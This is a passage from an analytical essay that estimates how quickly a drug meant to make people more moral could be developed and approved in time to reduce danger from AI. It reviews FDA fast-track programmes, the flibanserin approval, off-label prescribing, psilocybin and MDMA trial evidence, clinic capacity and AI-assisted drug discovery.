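| Fast track | More meetings, and the option to submit the application in parts | Potential to meet an unmet medical need |
| Breakthrough therapy | Intensive advice from senior staff | Early clinical evidence of a substantial improvement over existing treatments |
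| Accelerated approval | Approval based on an indirect or early measure of benefit | A meaningful advantage over existing treatments |
| Priority review | A decision four months sooner | A significant improvement in safety or effectiveness |

The FDA considers a condition serious if it causes illness that substantially affects a person's daily life. Ordinary selfishness seldom does much damage to the selfish person's own health, though it may badly harm other people. An enhancer for healthy people would therefore be ineligible for all four programmes, unless its maker obtained a voucher for faster review.

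The greatest loss would be accelerated approval, which could otherwise have let a company sell the drug on the basis of a laboratory measure while a longer trial tested whether the drug changed people's conduct.

European rules are similar. Conditional approval, which allows a drug onto the market with incomplete data, is mainly for life-threatening, seriously disabling or rare diseases. Accelerated assessment is broader, covering medicines of major interest for public health. A company could argue that a moral enhancer qualifies, but only if the drug counted as a medicine.

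### Flibanserin and a disputed benefit

The history of flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, shows how long a dispute over a modest benefit can last. The German company Boehringer Ingelheim developed it as an antidepressant, but it did not work well enough. The company then tested it for hypoactive sexual desire disorder, a lack of desire that causes distress, and applied for approval in October 2009.

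In June 2010 the FDA's outside advisers recommended against approving flibanserin, and the agency refused it in August. In the two main trials, women on the drug had satisfying sexual experiences slightly more often than those on placebo. But their daily diaries did not show a significant increase in desire, the drug's intended effect. Boehringer stopped developing the drug and sold it to a small American company, Sprout Pharmaceuticals.

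A third trial measured desire with a questionnaire that asked women about the previous four weeks, and this time the improvement was significant. Sprout applied again in 2013, but the FDA refused again that September because it thought the small benefit did not outweigh the risks of low blood pressure, fainting and sleepiness, particularly if women drank alcohol or took certain other medicines. Sprout appealed unsuccessfully, then ran more studies on drug interactions and on driving ability the morning after a dose.

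Sprout resubmitted the application in February 2015. A new advisory committee voted 18 to 6 for approval with safety restrictions, and the FDA approved the drug on August 18. Across the three trials, of about 2,400 women in total, flibanserin added between half and one satisfying sexual event a month compared with placebo. About 10% more women reported a meaningful improvement on the drug than on placebo. The FDA required a prominent warning about alcohol and special certification for prescribers and pharmacies.

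A campaign partly funded by Sprout had accused the FDA of treating women's sexual problems less seriously than men's. Critics of the approval thought this pressure had influenced the decision. The new studies resolved some of the safety questions, but the benefit was still small, so the criticism had some merit.

Flibanserin took five years and ten months to go from first application to approval, about five years longer than a standard review. That is an extreme case, since Brown and colleagues found that drugs needing more than one round of review took about 1.8 years longer overall. But the dispute over a moral enhancer could easily be worse. Flibanserin was for a recognised diagnosis, and the FDA could ask patients who wanted treatment whether they felt better. People who lack concern for others are often content, and their opinion of their own morals would be poor evidence.

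### Seeking approval for a disorder

A company could avoid much of this by testing its drug on people with a recognised disorder that involves aggression or callousness. One such disorder is intermittent explosive disorder, for which Azevan has tested SRX246. Another is conduct disorder, in which children or teenagers repeatedly violate the rights of others. Psychiatrists have a separate label for those who also show little guilt or empathy. The closest adult equivalent of conduct disorder is antisocial personality disorder.

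Regulators accept reduced aggression as a benefit in some patients. In 2006 the FDA approved risperidone, an antipsychotic, for irritability in autistic children, including aggression and severe tantrums. The main trials lasted eight weeks. If regulators accepted similarly short trials for a drug against aggression, development would take over three and a half years less than if phase 2 and phase 3 each followed people for two years. The drug could also qualify for the faster programmes if it treated a serious disorder.

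The company would still need to complete the usual trial phases, and recruitment might be slow because people with antisocial personality disorder rarely seek treatment for it. Many are in prison, and US rules restrict research on prisoners to protect them from pressure to take part.

An approval of this kind would also provide little evidence about how the drug affects healthy people. A drug might stop violent outbursts by making patients drowsy, which would not help someone who is deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model. People who rarely lose their temper might get only the side effects. Even if a drug reduced callousness in a trial of teenagers, that would not show that it would make an average adult more considerate.

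### Prescribing off-label

Off-label use could save far more time, because it would avoid the nearly seven years that a repurposed drug would need for trials and approval. Doctors in the United States are generally free to prescribe off-label, so a doctor could prescribe citalopram or propranolol today to a healthy person who wanted to behave better.

Some musicians and public speakers already take propranolol to control stage fright, which is a precedent for giving drugs to healthy people. In 2009 the American Academy of Neurology advised that neurologists may prescribe drugs to improve healthy adults' memory or thinking, but have no duty to do so. The same reasoning could apply to a drug that improves moral behaviour.

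This is a problem for the second premise of the timing objection, that no moral enhancer can reach the people who matter in time. If the important decisions about AI depend on a few hundred people, doctors could supply them all with an available drug within weeks. The premise then holds only if no available drug works well enough, or if those people refuse to take one.

Nobody has shown that taking citalopram or propranolol daily improves healthy people's conduct, or established what dose they would need. The people who asked for such a prescription would also tend to be those who already worried about their effect on others.

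Off-label use does not usually produce the missing evidence either, because doctors do not compare their patients with a placebo group and rarely measure anything like honesty or fairness. Companies generally can't advertise a drug for an unapproved use, and the makers of cheap generic drugs have little reason to pay for a trial. A public funder could run a trial of daily citalopram while doctors were already prescribing it, but the first useful results would still take about two and a half years.

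A new molecule can't take this route until a regulator has approved it for something. Its maker could first seek approval for intermittent explosive disorder, and once the drug was approved, doctors could prescribe it to healthy people. If development took 8.3 years, the median Brown and colleagues found, a new drug that entered human trials in January 2027 would be approved in 2035.

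## Psilocybin and MDMA as test cases

Two old drugs with possible moral effects are already close to an FDA decision on approval. Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, is awaiting a decision as a treatment for depression, and MDMA, also known as ecstasy, is awaiting one for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Many people who take either drug say they feel closer to others. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, a bioethics paper, suggests that people could use such drugs to improve themselves morally, but only as an aid to psychotherapy or spiritual practice.

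### Psilocybin and concern for others

In a phase 1 trial of COMP360, a synthetic psilocybin made by the British company Compass Pathways, 89 healthy volunteers took a single dose of 10 mg or 25 mg, or a placebo. Researchers tested their empathy, sense of social responsibility and willingness to share the day before the dose, a week after it and 12 weeks after it. *The effects of psilocybin on cognitive and emotional functions in healthy participants* (Rucker, Marwood and colleagues, 2022) reports no difference between the groups that was large enough to matter. But with about 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.73 standard deviations or more, over twice the typical effect of an antidepressant.

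*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from another questionnaire in the same trial. Volunteers rated how much their values had changed since the session, from −2 (a strong decrease) to +2 (a strong increase). After 12 weeks, the average rating for concern for others was 0.15 on placebo, 0.53 on 10 mg and 0.66 on 25 mg. Volunteers on 10 mg also said they cared less about worldly achievement, which might be a useful change in someone who runs an AI company and is racing competitors.

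The volunteers believed they had become more caring, but the tests they took before and after the dose did not detect it. Their scores for agreeableness, a personality trait that includes kindness and cooperation, did not improve either. People are not very good at judging how much they have changed, so the before-and-after tests are probably the better evidence.

One dose of psilocybin increased how strongly depressed patients said they felt for other people. In *Psilocybin increases emotional empathy in patients with major depression*, Jungwirth, von Rotz and colleagues (2024) gave 25 patients psilocybin and 26 a placebo, along with several sessions of psychological support. Before and after treatment, the patients looked at 40 photographs of people and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they felt for each person. Eight days after the dose, the psilocybin group's average rating was 1.12 points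 higher than the placebo group's, and a difference remained after two weeks, when the study ended. Psilocybin did not make patients better at identifying what the people in the photographs were feeling.

The increase was clear only for photographs of happy or calm people. For photographs of sad, angry or shocked people, it could have been due to chance. Depression makes it hard to share in other people's happiness, so the drug may simply have relieved a symptom. Moral enhancement depends more on how people respond to suffering.

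*Catalyst for change*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which patients given psilocybin felt more connected to themselves, other people and the world after six weeks than patients given escitalopram, a common antidepressant. In interviews from another study, 17 of 19 patients described a similar change. But this kind of connectedness is partly about the patient's own life, and people can feel more connected to others without treating them better.

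Evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory is scarce. *Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness* describes the findings on moral reasoning and prosocial behaviour as strongly mixed. It mentions two large samples of offenders in which a diagnosis of hallucinogen use disorder predicted less reoffending and fewer arrests for violence against partners. These outcomes matter, but nobody assigned the offenders to take hallucinogens, so those who chose to may already have been less violent.

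### MDMA and generosity

MDMA has a stronger and better established effect on how people feel. *Does ±3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (ecstasy) induce subjective feelings of social connection in humans?* combined 27 placebo-controlled studies and found a moderate-to-large effect on how sociable people said they felt. *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy* found that the drug increases emotional empathy (feeling what another person feels) but not cognitive empathy (working out what they feel).

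It is less clear that MDMA makes people behave more generously. In *Acute effects of MDMA on trust, cooperative behaviour and empathy*, Borissova, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) gave 25 experienced users 100 mg of MDMA on one visit and a placebo on another, a week apart. Between two and four hours after each dose, the volunteers chose how to split £5 with another participant and how much of £5 to put into a common pot, which the researchers would double and share equally among everyone. MDMA made them feel closer to others, but they did not give or contribute significantly more. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure the evidence that a drug has no effect, favoured no effect on empathy or cooperation.

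Other experiments had different results. In one, reviewed in *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and "Entactogens"* (Preller and Vollenweider, 2019), men made more altruistic choices after 125 mg of MDMA, but the choices of women, who were already generous on placebo, did not change. A 75 mg dose had no effect on the same test. In another experiment, people on MDMA were more generous to a friend but not to a stranger. A drug with this effect would strengthen people's bias towards those close to them, which Persson and Savulescu want to weaken.

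Preller and Vollenweider also report that neither psilocybin nor MDMA changed people's answers to moral dilemmas. Citalopram, an ordinary antidepressant, did change them, so by this measure it has more evidence behind it than either drug.

### Knowing which drug you took

Trials of both drugs have a serious problem with blinding, which means keeping participants from knowing whether they took the drug or the placebo. Participants who have visual hallucinations know they did not take a placebo. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues think their volunteers very probably knew which they had taken, and Jungwirth and colleagues did not ask theirs. In the second phase 3 trial of MDMA for PTSD, 94% of the MDMA group and 75% of the placebo group correctly guessed which they had received.

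Many volunteers have heard that psychedelics make people more loving, and may report this change because they expect it. Such expectations should affect self-ratings most and choices about real money least, and the published results roughly fit that pattern. The results would also fit if the drugs changed people's feelings but not their conduct, and neither explanation suggests that the drugs improve moral behaviour.

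Researchers can replace the placebo with a low dose or with another drug that has noticeable effects. Compass used 1 mg of psilocybin as the comparison in two of its trials, but most people feel little at that dose. A dose strong enough to convince people they got the full treatment might also have some of its benefit. In Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues' analysis, 10 mg changed people's reported values about as much as 25 mg did.

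The drug's noticeable effects may also be part of how it works. Volunteers who had stronger feelings of bliss and unity during the session tended to report more concern for others afterwards. If the experience itself causes the change, no trial could completely hide from participants whether they took the drug without removing the benefit. Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring how participants behave when they don't know they are being observed.

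### COMP360's eight years

Unlike most drug developers, Compass did not need to find a target or a molecule for COMP360. The chemist Albert Hofmann isolated psilocybin in the late 1950s, and psychiatrists gave it to patients in the 1960s, until drug laws stopped most of the research. The table counts time from the first volunteer's screening visit in the phase 1 trial.

| Date | Event | Years since first visit |
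|---|---|---|
| August 17, 2018 | First volunteer attends phase 1 | 0 |
| October 2018 | FDA grants breakthrough designation | 0.2 |
| November 2021 | Compass reports phase 2b results | 3.2 |
| June 23, 2025 | Compass reports results of COMP005, its first phase 3 trial | 6.8 |
| July 7, 2026 | Compass reports six-month results of COMP006, its second phase 3 trial | 7.9 |
| November 9, 2026 | Compass completes its application | 8.2 |
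| January to June 2027 | Company's target for a US launch | 8.4 to 8.9 |

The FDA granted breakthrough designation only two months after the first visit because university researchers had already reported promising results with psilocybin. The designation gave Compass more help from the FDA, but patients still had to enrol, take the drug and complete months of follow-up.

All three efficacy trials enrolled people with treatment-resistant depression, meaning depression that had not improved after at least two other treatments. The main measure was the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, on which a clinician scores ten symptoms for a total of up to 60 points. In the phase 2b trial of 233 patients, scores three weeks after treatment had fallen by 6.6 points more with a single 25 mg dose than with a 1 mg dose.

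The benefit was smaller in phase 3. COMP005, with 258 patients, compared one 25 mg dose with a placebo and found a difference of 3.6 points after six weeks. COMP006, with nearly 600 participants (Pinching, 2026, *Compass Pathways reports six‑month data confirming durable profile of COMP360*), compared two 25 mg doses with two 1 mg doses and found a difference of 3.8 points (Particle.news, *Compass Pathways’ Psilocybin Therapy Hits Phase 3 Goal in Treatment-Resistant Depression*). The trials measured the effect at different times, which may explain some of the decrease, but promising early results often shrink in larger trials.

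Kuntz (2026), in *NDA Submission Complete*, reports that 39% of patients on the higher dose in COMP006 had improved by at least a quarter by week six and were still better at week 26. The figure for a single dose in COMP005 was 25%. Researchers usually define a response as an improvement of at least half, so these percentages use an easier standard. A benefit that lasts six months after two doses would still be valuable to people whose current depression had lasted over three years on average.

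Compass may miss its target for launching the drug. It had hoped for a decision within two months under a voucher scheme that the FDA has reportedly suspended, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026). Without the voucher, the usual 60-day check of the application would end in early January 2027. A priority review would then take six months and a standard review ten, so the FDA would decide in July or November 2027.

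Either date is only a goal, and the FDA could decide sooner. If it approves COMP360 on one of those dates, the drug will have taken 8.9 or 9.2 years from first visit to approval. That is somewhat longer than the median of 8.3 years that Brown and colleagues found for new drugs, even though COMP360 had decades of earlier human use, breakthrough designation and no failed phase 3 trial.

### Usona's application and other psilocybin news

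Compass may not be the first to win approval for psilocybin. The Usona Institute, a nonprofit in Wisconsin, has developed its own synthetic version for major depressive disorder, which covers a much broader group of patients than Compass is targeting. Usona started its phase 3 trial in March 2024, according to *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* (Parrish, 2026).

Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reported on November 2 that Usona had completed its application, but neither Usona nor the FDA had confirmed this by November 27. If the report is correct, Usona completed the application about two years and eight months after starting phase 3. Usona's product also has breakthrough designation, and a broader indication would let doctors prescribe it to more people.

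On November 17, the White House withdrew its nominee to lead the FDA, so a temporary chief is in charge while the agency considers these applications, according to Psychedelics Today's *Weekly Psychedelic News, November 19, 2026* (2026). Another company, Helus Pharma, said its modified form of psilocin, the substance psilocybin turns into in the body, had succeeded in its first phase 3 depression trial, but also reported three serious adverse events related to the treatment.

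### MDMA's refusal and return

MDMA has taken far longer. Some American therapists were using it in the 1970s, before the Drug Enforcement Administration banned it in 1985. In 1986, the campaigner Rick Doblin founded the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, partly to get MDMA approved as a medicine. The group's first American trial in patients with PTSD began in 2004, and the FDA granted the treatment breakthrough designation in 2017.

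The two phase 3 trials combined psychotherapy with three day-long sessions on MDMA or a placebo. In the first, with 90 participants, 67% of the MDMA group no longer met the criteria for PTSD at the end, compared with 32% of the placebo group. In the second, with 104 participants, the figures were 71% and 48%. These benefits are larger than COMP360's. The developer of the MDMA treatment applied for approval in December 2023 and changed its name to Lykos Therapeutics soon afterwards.

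In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the evidence did not show MDMA-assisted therapy worked, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The agency refused approval that August and asked for another phase 3 trial. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Psychedelics and FDA Approval* notes that the refusal surprised many people because the agency had designated the therapy a breakthrough seven years earlier.

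The reviewers and advisers had several objections:

- Most participants could tell which treatment they had received.
- Many had taken MDMA before, so they may have expected it to help.
- The evidence that the benefit lasted was weak.
- The trials had not properly recorded effects such as euphoria, which bear on the risk of abuse.
- Therapists had behaved improperly towards a participant in an earlier trial.

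Most of these problems would apply at least as strongly to a trial of MDMA as a moral enhancer. PTSD has an established interview that a trained assessor can conduct without knowing which treatment the patient received, and the FDA was still not satisfied. No such interview exists for moral character. The misconduct also shows the danger of giving people a drug that makes them more trusting and then leaving them with someone who has power over them.

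Lykos, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, resubmitted its application in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026 Recap* (Derman, 2026). *Daily Drug War Digest* (2026) reported the news on August 11. If the FDA takes the usual six months for a major resubmission, it should decide by about February 2027, nearly 23 years after the first American trial in patients began. Lack of money and drug laws caused much of that delay, so it is a poor guide to how long a well-funded company would need. The two and a half years between the refusal and a second decision are more relevant, since any company could lose that much time.

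### From approval to the first patients

Approval alone would not let doctors prescribe COMP360. Psilocybin and MDMA are both in Schedule I, the legal category for drugs with a high risk of abuse and no accepted medical use. According to Psychiatric Times, the DEA and the states must move COMP360 to a less restricted category before Compass can sell it.

Federal law generally gives the DEA 90 days to reclassify a drug after the FDA approves it and the health department recommends a category. To launch by the end of June 2027, Compass would need approval by about the start of April, unless the DEA acted faster. Approval in July would probably lead to a launch in October 2027, and approval in November to one in February 2028. Some states follow the federal decision automatically, but others have to change their own rules.

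Patients will take psilocybin under supervision, not at home. In COMP006 they took it in a controlled setting with a trained therapist, according to pharmaphorum's *Compass points to strong psilocybin data in depression*. Psychedelic Alpha's sources say Usona is working with the FDA on a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a set of safety rules that can limit a drug to certified clinics and staff. Such rules could also make it harder to treat healthy people off-label.

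Hospitals and clinics also need time to prepare. Mark Niciu, a psychiatrist at the University of Iowa, told a congressional hearing in November that introducing the treatment might take "months to years" after approval, according to Psychedelics Today.

### How many people clinics could treat

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public health system for former soldiers, has chosen ten sites for psychedelic treatment. Psychedelics Today reports that the department expects difficulty reaching 1,000 patients in the first year, an average of 100 per site.

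The number of clinics offering psilocybin could grow quickly. Spravato, a ketamine-based nasal spray for depression, also requires supervision in a clinic. *How J&J paved the way for Compass’ coming psychedelic drug launch* (Bell, 2026) reports that few psychiatric clinics had the space, staff and expertise for Spravato when it launched seven years ago, and that thousands now do. If 2,000 clinics each treated 100 people a year with psilocybin, the total would be 200,000 people a year, or 20,000 if only a tenth of those clinics offered it at first.

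Therapists' time gives a second estimate. Sessions in the phase 1 trial lasted six to eight hours, and each volunteer had a dedicated therapist. Compass gave two doses in COMP006, and Jungwirth and colleagues added five hour-long sessions of preparation and follow-up. Combining the longer session with these figures gives

2 × 8 + 5 = 21 hours per patient.

A therapist who spends 1,000 hours a year with patients could treat about 48 people, so 200,000 patients would need about 4,200 full-time therapists. Rucker and colleagues tested treating up to six people in one room, but each still had a therapist, so this saves more space than labour. MDMA requires even more staff. Its phase 3 trials used two therapists and many more hours of psychotherapy, totalling about 84 therapist-hours per patient.

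At 200,000 people a year, giving psilocybin to every American adult would take more than a thousand years. Supervised psychedelic treatment therefore can't help in time if reducing the danger from AI requires nearly everyone to become morally better. If the danger depends instead on 300 company heads, researchers and officials, treating them would take 6,300 therapist-hours, which seven full-time therapists could provide in a year.

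Those 300 people would not have to wait for FDA approval to take psilocybin. Oregon lets adults take it at licensed service centres without a medical diagnosis, though it remains illegal under federal law. A leader could travel there this month to try it as a moral enhancer, but we lack evidence that it would improve their decisions.

### What approval for depression would establish

Approval would show that the FDA considers psilocybin's benefits greater than its risks when it is given under supervision to certain patients with depression. It would also settle practical questions that would arise in any later use, including how to make the drug consistently, what dose to give and how to supervise a session.

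A trial of psilocybin for depression would provide little evidence about morals, because the depression scale measures symptoms such as sadness, poor sleep and loss of appetite. Only the item on inability to feel comes close to measuring moral feeling, because it covers lost feelings for friends and family. Jungwirth and colleagues found no significant link between relief from depression and increased empathy in patients who took psilocybin, so we can't assume that a drug that relieves depression also increases empathy.

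Evidence on the drug's safety in healthy people is also thin. None of the 60 healthy volunteers who took COMP360 in phase 1 had a serious adverse event, but with so few people the true risk could be as high as 5%. The trial also excluded anyone with a personal or close family history of psychiatric disorder. A programme for AI leaders would have to exclude the same people or accept an unmeasured risk.

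Approval would make the missing research easier. Researchers need special licences and secure storage for psilocybin because it is a Schedule I drug, and rescheduling would relax those rules for an approved product. They could then give healthy adults either psilocybin or an active comparison drug and test their honesty and generosity over the following year, with some tests disguised as ordinary events. If enrolment took 16 months, as it typically does, a trial that began in January 2028 would finish in about May 2030.

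## How much time could be saved, including by AI

For most of the 14 years it takes to develop an average drug, no trial participants are taking it. Special FDA programmes, better organisation and AI could all shorten that time, but they can't shorten the follow-up a trial needs.

### What the faster programmes are worth

Brown and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how each factor relates to development time while holding the others constant. Four factors had a clear association with the time from the first human test to approval:

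| Factor | Associated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 3.0 years shorter | 1.5 to 4.5 years shorter |
| Breakthrough designation | 1.3 years shorter | 0 to 2.6 years shorter |
| Orphan designation (for rare diseases) | 1.5 years longer | 0.4 to 2.6 years longer |
| More than one round of review | 1.8 years longer | 0.4 to 3.2 years longer |

Subtracting the first two figures from the typical 9.1 years leaves 4.8 years for a drug with both accelerated approval and breakthrough designation. But a company could not count on saving that much, because the FDA does not choose drugs for these programmes at random. Breakthrough designation goes to drugs with unusually good early results, and a drug that works very well needs smaller trials even without the designation. None of the factors in the published results measures how well the drugs worked, so the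 regression may overestimate how much time the programmes save.

The figure for orphan drugs has the same problem, since a label for rare diseases is unlikely to slow drugs down by itself. Brown and colleagues suggest that these drugs take longer because patients are hard to find and companies may need to develop new ways to measure improvement. A moral enhancer would have plenty of potential volunteers, but it would certainly need a new measure.

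Accelerated approval probably saves time, since the company can apply with earlier evidence. The benefit of breakthrough designation is less certain. COMP360 had the designation almost from the start, and Compass still needed more than eight years to apply. An enhancer for healthy people would not qualify for either programme, so any estimate for one should start from the full 9.1 years.

### The fastest drugs on record

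Of the drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, osimertinib spent the least time in clinical development. This lung cancer drug entered human trials on March 6, 2013 and won accelerated approval about 2.7 years later, on November 13, 2015. Biologists already knew the mutation that made many tumours resistant to earlier drugs of the same kind, so the company could enrol patients who had it. Doctors could see on a scan within weeks whether a tumour was shrinking.

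The FDA granted full approval in March 2017, 16 months after accelerated approval. Accelerated approval therefore appears to save some time only because the company finishes part of the work later. This would hardly matter for a moral enhancer, since people could take the drug in the meantime.

Elexacaftor, one of three drugs in Vertex's cystic fibrosis treatment Trikafta, spent 1,043 days in clinical development without accelerated approval. Faults in a single gene cause the disease, and scientists had identified that gene in 1989, thirty years before the approval. A simple breathing test shows whether a patient's lungs are working better. Trikafta was also Vertex's fourth cystic fibrosis treatment, so the company knew which patients to enrol and what the FDA would want to see. The first three had each spent more than 2,000 days in clinical development.

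A moral enhancer would have few of these advantages. It has no established target, and although trust games and choices about electric shocks give results within hours, no regulator has accepted them as evidence of a benefit. Earlier drugs would help only partly, because no company has taken a moral enhancer through the FDA and learned what sort of trial the agency would accept. A second moral enhancer might be quick, but the first would be more like Vertex's earlier drugs, which took over five years each even though the gene involved was known.

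Both record holders were also for serious diseases, which made it easier to accept side effects and gaps in the evidence.

### How much the review matters

A standard FDA review takes a year, which is 12% of the median time from first human test to approval and 7% of the 14 years from idea to market. An instant decision would save less time than a company loses by picking the wrong dose in phase 2.

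Priority review cut review times by 103 days on average in Brown and colleagues' data. This is about 3% of the median clinical development time, and they found no significant link between priority review and the total time. Companies have still paid $100 million or more for a priority review voucher, nearly $1 million for each day saved, because each extra day of sales is worth a great deal.

A few reviews have been much faster. The leukaemia drug blinatumomab took 75 days from application to approval, and the COVID-19 drug remdesivir took 76. The FDA allowed emergency use of remdesivir on May 1, 2020, nearly six months before approving it. US law allows emergency use only for illnesses caused by biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents, so Congress would have to change the law before the FDA could allow emergency use of a drug against a danger from AI.

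### The national priority vouchers

The FDA announced a far more ambitious scheme on June 17, 2025, according to Tobolowsky, Butler and Livornese (2025), in *FDA’s New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed*. The agency promised to decide on selected drugs within one to two months of the final application. The FDA said in its announcement that companies would submit the manufacturing details and draft label at least 60 days early. A team of specialists would read the clinical data in advance, then meet for one day to discuss it. Part of the time saved would therefore come from starting the review before the official review period began.

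This scheme might have suited a moral enhancer better than the older programmes. A drug could qualify by serving any of five national priorities, so it did not always have to treat a serious condition. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists "public health crisis response" among them, and also covers new uses of existing drugs. A government frightened enough of AI could perhaps have argued that a moral enhancer met that priority. However, the standards of evidence stayed the same, and the agency reserved the right to take longer if the main trials gave ambiguous results, as the first trials of a moral enhancer very likely would.

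The FDA awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Other reviews ran late, and two regulatory experts told Reuters they found the delays reassuring because the one- to two-month target had made them wonder how rigorous the reviews would be. Newsday reported that managers had told staff working on an obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline.

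Critics also objected to how the agency chose the drugs. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the scheme "the worst of both worlds" (quoted in Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*). She thought it invited political influence and offered little practical benefit, because many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast reviews.

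Marty Makary, the commissioner who created the scheme, left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On November 12, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the scheme. One source said companies could still apply, but their applications would not advance. The health department replied that the pilot was continuing and that the FDA was refining it using comments from a June public hearing. The FDA's *FAQs* also still allow for further awards. The pilot may not have formally ended, but six months without a new voucher support Reuters' account. Nine drugs remain in the scheme, including both versions of psilocybin, and the agency's career scientists are again setting their timetables.

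A voucher would have saved a moral enhancer about ten months at most. That could be enough if the drug were otherwise going to miss the deadline by six months, but not if it were going to miss it by five years.

### Finding a molecule with AI

Rentosertib is probably the best example of what AI has done for drug discovery, because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company's software identified a protein called TNIK as a likely cause of the scarring, then generated molecules that might block it.

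Insilico got from a target to a compound ready for formal safety testing in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts direct spending on the work at only about $150,000. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives 30 months as the time from the start of the project to clinical testing. An average drug takes four to six years to reach that point, so AI seems to have saved one and a half to three and a half years.

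Rentosertib's human trials have not gone faster than usual. Phase 1 began in early 2022, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in phase 3 in September 2026, about four and a half years later. Ordinary drugs take roughly four years to get through phases 1 and 2.

The phase 2a results were promising but uncertain. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients one of three doses of rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo, and the most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by 98 ml among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml among the 17 on placebo.

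The difference between those two groups is therefore about 119 ml. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98 ml as a significant gain over placebo, but that figure is the change since the start of treatment. Combining the published confidence intervals for each group gives a rough 95% interval of −11 to 248 ml for the difference between them, which includes zero, so only phase 3 can show whether the drug works.

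Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further along. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software that combines physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion at the end of 2022, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*. It then tested the drug in two phase 3 trials with more than 1,800 adults. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

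Zasocitinib had nearly all the advantages that made osimertinib and elexacaftor fast. An older drug, Sotyktu, acts on the same target. Doctors can see whether zasocitinib works by looking at the skin. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on it had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA gave zasocitinib a priority review. Even so, the FDA's decision will come more than four years after Takeda bought the drug.

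AI might also save time by choosing compounds that are less likely to fail. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but may not keep that advantage in later trials. One AI-discovered drug, from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, did not get past an early trial. Few AI-discovered drugs have reached human trials, so it is too soon to say whether they fail less often.

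Finding a target for moral behaviour would be harder than finding TNIK. Researchers studying lung disease can compare scarred tissue with healthy tissue and measure thousands of genes and proteins in each. Research on moral behaviour has produced no comparable data. Better software can't identify a reliable target if the data lack the evidence for one, though it could help researchers decide which experiments to run next.

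### Running trials with AI

More time could be saved in enrolment, which takes 16 months per trial, and in the gaps between trials, which total 17 months. If AI halved the gaps and the enrolment time in phases 2 and 3, it would save about two years, roughly as much as it saved Insilico before human trials. This would also speed up a repurposed drug, which faster discovery would not help because chemists already know how to make it.

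Language models are well suited to much of this work. They can read medical records to find eligible patients, draft trial protocols, check data for errors and write most of an application. In a small test, TrialGPT, a tool from the US National Institutes of Health, reduced the time people spent screening patients for trials by about 40%. The FDA has given its staff an AI assistant, Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels.

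These tools have not yet shortened the industry's average timelines. Both enrolment and the gaps between trials took longer in 2025 than in 2024. A model can identify a suitable patient in seconds, but somebody still has to ask the patient to take part, and the patient may say no. Hospitals must also sign contracts, ethics committees must meet and factories must make the pills.

A trial of a moral enhancer could recruit quickly without help from AI, because almost any healthy adult could take part. In 2020 Pfizer enrolled more than 40,000 volunteers for its COVID-19 vaccine trial in under four months. Fewer people would volunteer to take a brain-altering drug every day for a year than to test a vaccine in a pandemic, but a trial that needs 1,000 volunteers could probably recruit them within a few months.

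### Amodei's forecast and the calendar

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. If every stage of drug development sped up that much, a drug that now takes 14 years would take about 17 months.

The obvious reply is that people's bodies don't speed up. If regulators want to know what a drug does after a year, someone has to take it for a year. Suppose people must spend C years taking the drug, and everything else takes R years at today's pace. If AI makes everything else s times as fast, the total is

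T = C + R/s.

T never falls below C, however large s becomes. If a new drug needs half a year of gradually increasing doses in phase 1, half a year of follow-up in phase 2 and a year in phase 3, C is 2 years and everything else takes 12 of the 14 years. For an existing drug that can skip phase 1, C is 1.5 years and everything else takes about 5.3 years. Two-year follow-up in both phases 2 and 3 would add 2.5 years to C in either case.

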